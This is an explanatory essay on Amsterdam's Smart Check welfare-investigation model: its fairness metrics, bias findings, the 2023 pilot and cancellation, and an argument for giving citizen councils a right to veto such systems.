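Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system and to consult the people it would affect. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records and visit people's homes, yet they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find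 more errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Since other data can reveal these attributes indirectly, the city also tested the results for bias.

Lighthouse Reports, a news organisation that investigated the model, obtained figures for the original version:

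| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among those who didn't need investigating, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among those flagged, share who didn't need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that it would investigate needlessly. It rejected the last row because it thought it was too concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. So officials deliberately moved towards the applicants' perspective. The rejected measure would have made the model look biased against Dutch applicants instead.

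The city's measure still didn't quite reflect the perspective of an applicant who had done nothing wrong, because it divided the mistakes by everyone in each group. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be investigated needlessly. Among people who didn't need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure made the gap look smaller because, as the figures imply, only 40% of non-Dutch applicants didn't need investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants.

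In late 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of applicants' year of birth and to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam.

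The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, because council members feared another scandal like the one that had brought down the Dutch government.

In May 2022, the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

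To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among those that hadn't, it did the reverse. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But full-time parents who didn't need investigating were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the change increased this difference. The city hadn't checked whether the model treated parents differently.

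It then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. Before the results came in, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, however, the bias reversed, and the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

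Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. But openresearch.amsterdam says it appeared to perform better than the old process, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two directly, which may partly explain the disagreement.

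The city could have fixed the excess of investigations fairly easily by raising the threshold, since more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. De Koning wanted perhaps another year to work on the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city couldn't be sure that it wasn't discriminating. The city council agreed in April 2024. By the city's estimate, the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

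### What a right to refuse would add

Citizen participation changed which data the Smart Check model used and, according to openresearch.amsterdam, played a crucial role. But the Participation Council had asked the city to stop the whole project, and the city treated this as advice about variables. Groot Wassink stopped the project 20 months later, after the pilot had gone badly.

Smart Check arguably met both of Skirpan and Gorelick's conditions, because the city justified its definition of fairness and the council had a way to dissent. Yet the city ran the model on real applicants after their representatives had rejected it. The conditions give people a way to object but don't require anyone to act on the objection. A right to refuse would have let the representatives stop the city from using the model in March 2022.

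The pilot's results give some support to such a right, because the council had warned that the system might discriminate. But refusing a new system means keeping the old one. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought the city had avoided this problem instead of solving it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, answered that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory.

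A veto in March 2022 might also have prevented the city from discovering its caseworkers' bias, because the city tested their decisions while developing the model. It could avoid this problem by letting a council veto the use of a system but not research on it, and by testing caseworkers' decisions for bias whether or not anyone wants to replace them.

It's also unclear who should hold a veto. Fifteen people can't easily represent about 35,000 welfare recipients, let alone future applicants. If Smart Check had worked as the city hoped, it would have spared some applicants a needless investigation, and they might have wanted the council to approve it. Any such body is also open to elite capture, in which its most advantaged members dominate it. But unlike a Deloitte consultant, a council member who receives benefits has to live with the result.

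Elected politicians have a stronger claim to speak for everyone, including taxpayers. But in Amsterdam, city council members learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council, not asking it to vote. Pulitzer Center reports that she thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all.

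A right to appeal individual decisions may not be an adequate substitute. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and didn't overcome their basic opposition to it. An appeal lets people argue that the system got their case wrong, but many recipients didn't want such a system to judge them at all.

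Even with a veto, people can choose only among the systems that officials propose. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city to end the project, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. A council would need the power to put such proposals on the agenda as well as to refuse those from officials. Amsterdam's Participation Council had neither power, and it ceased to exist in 2024.
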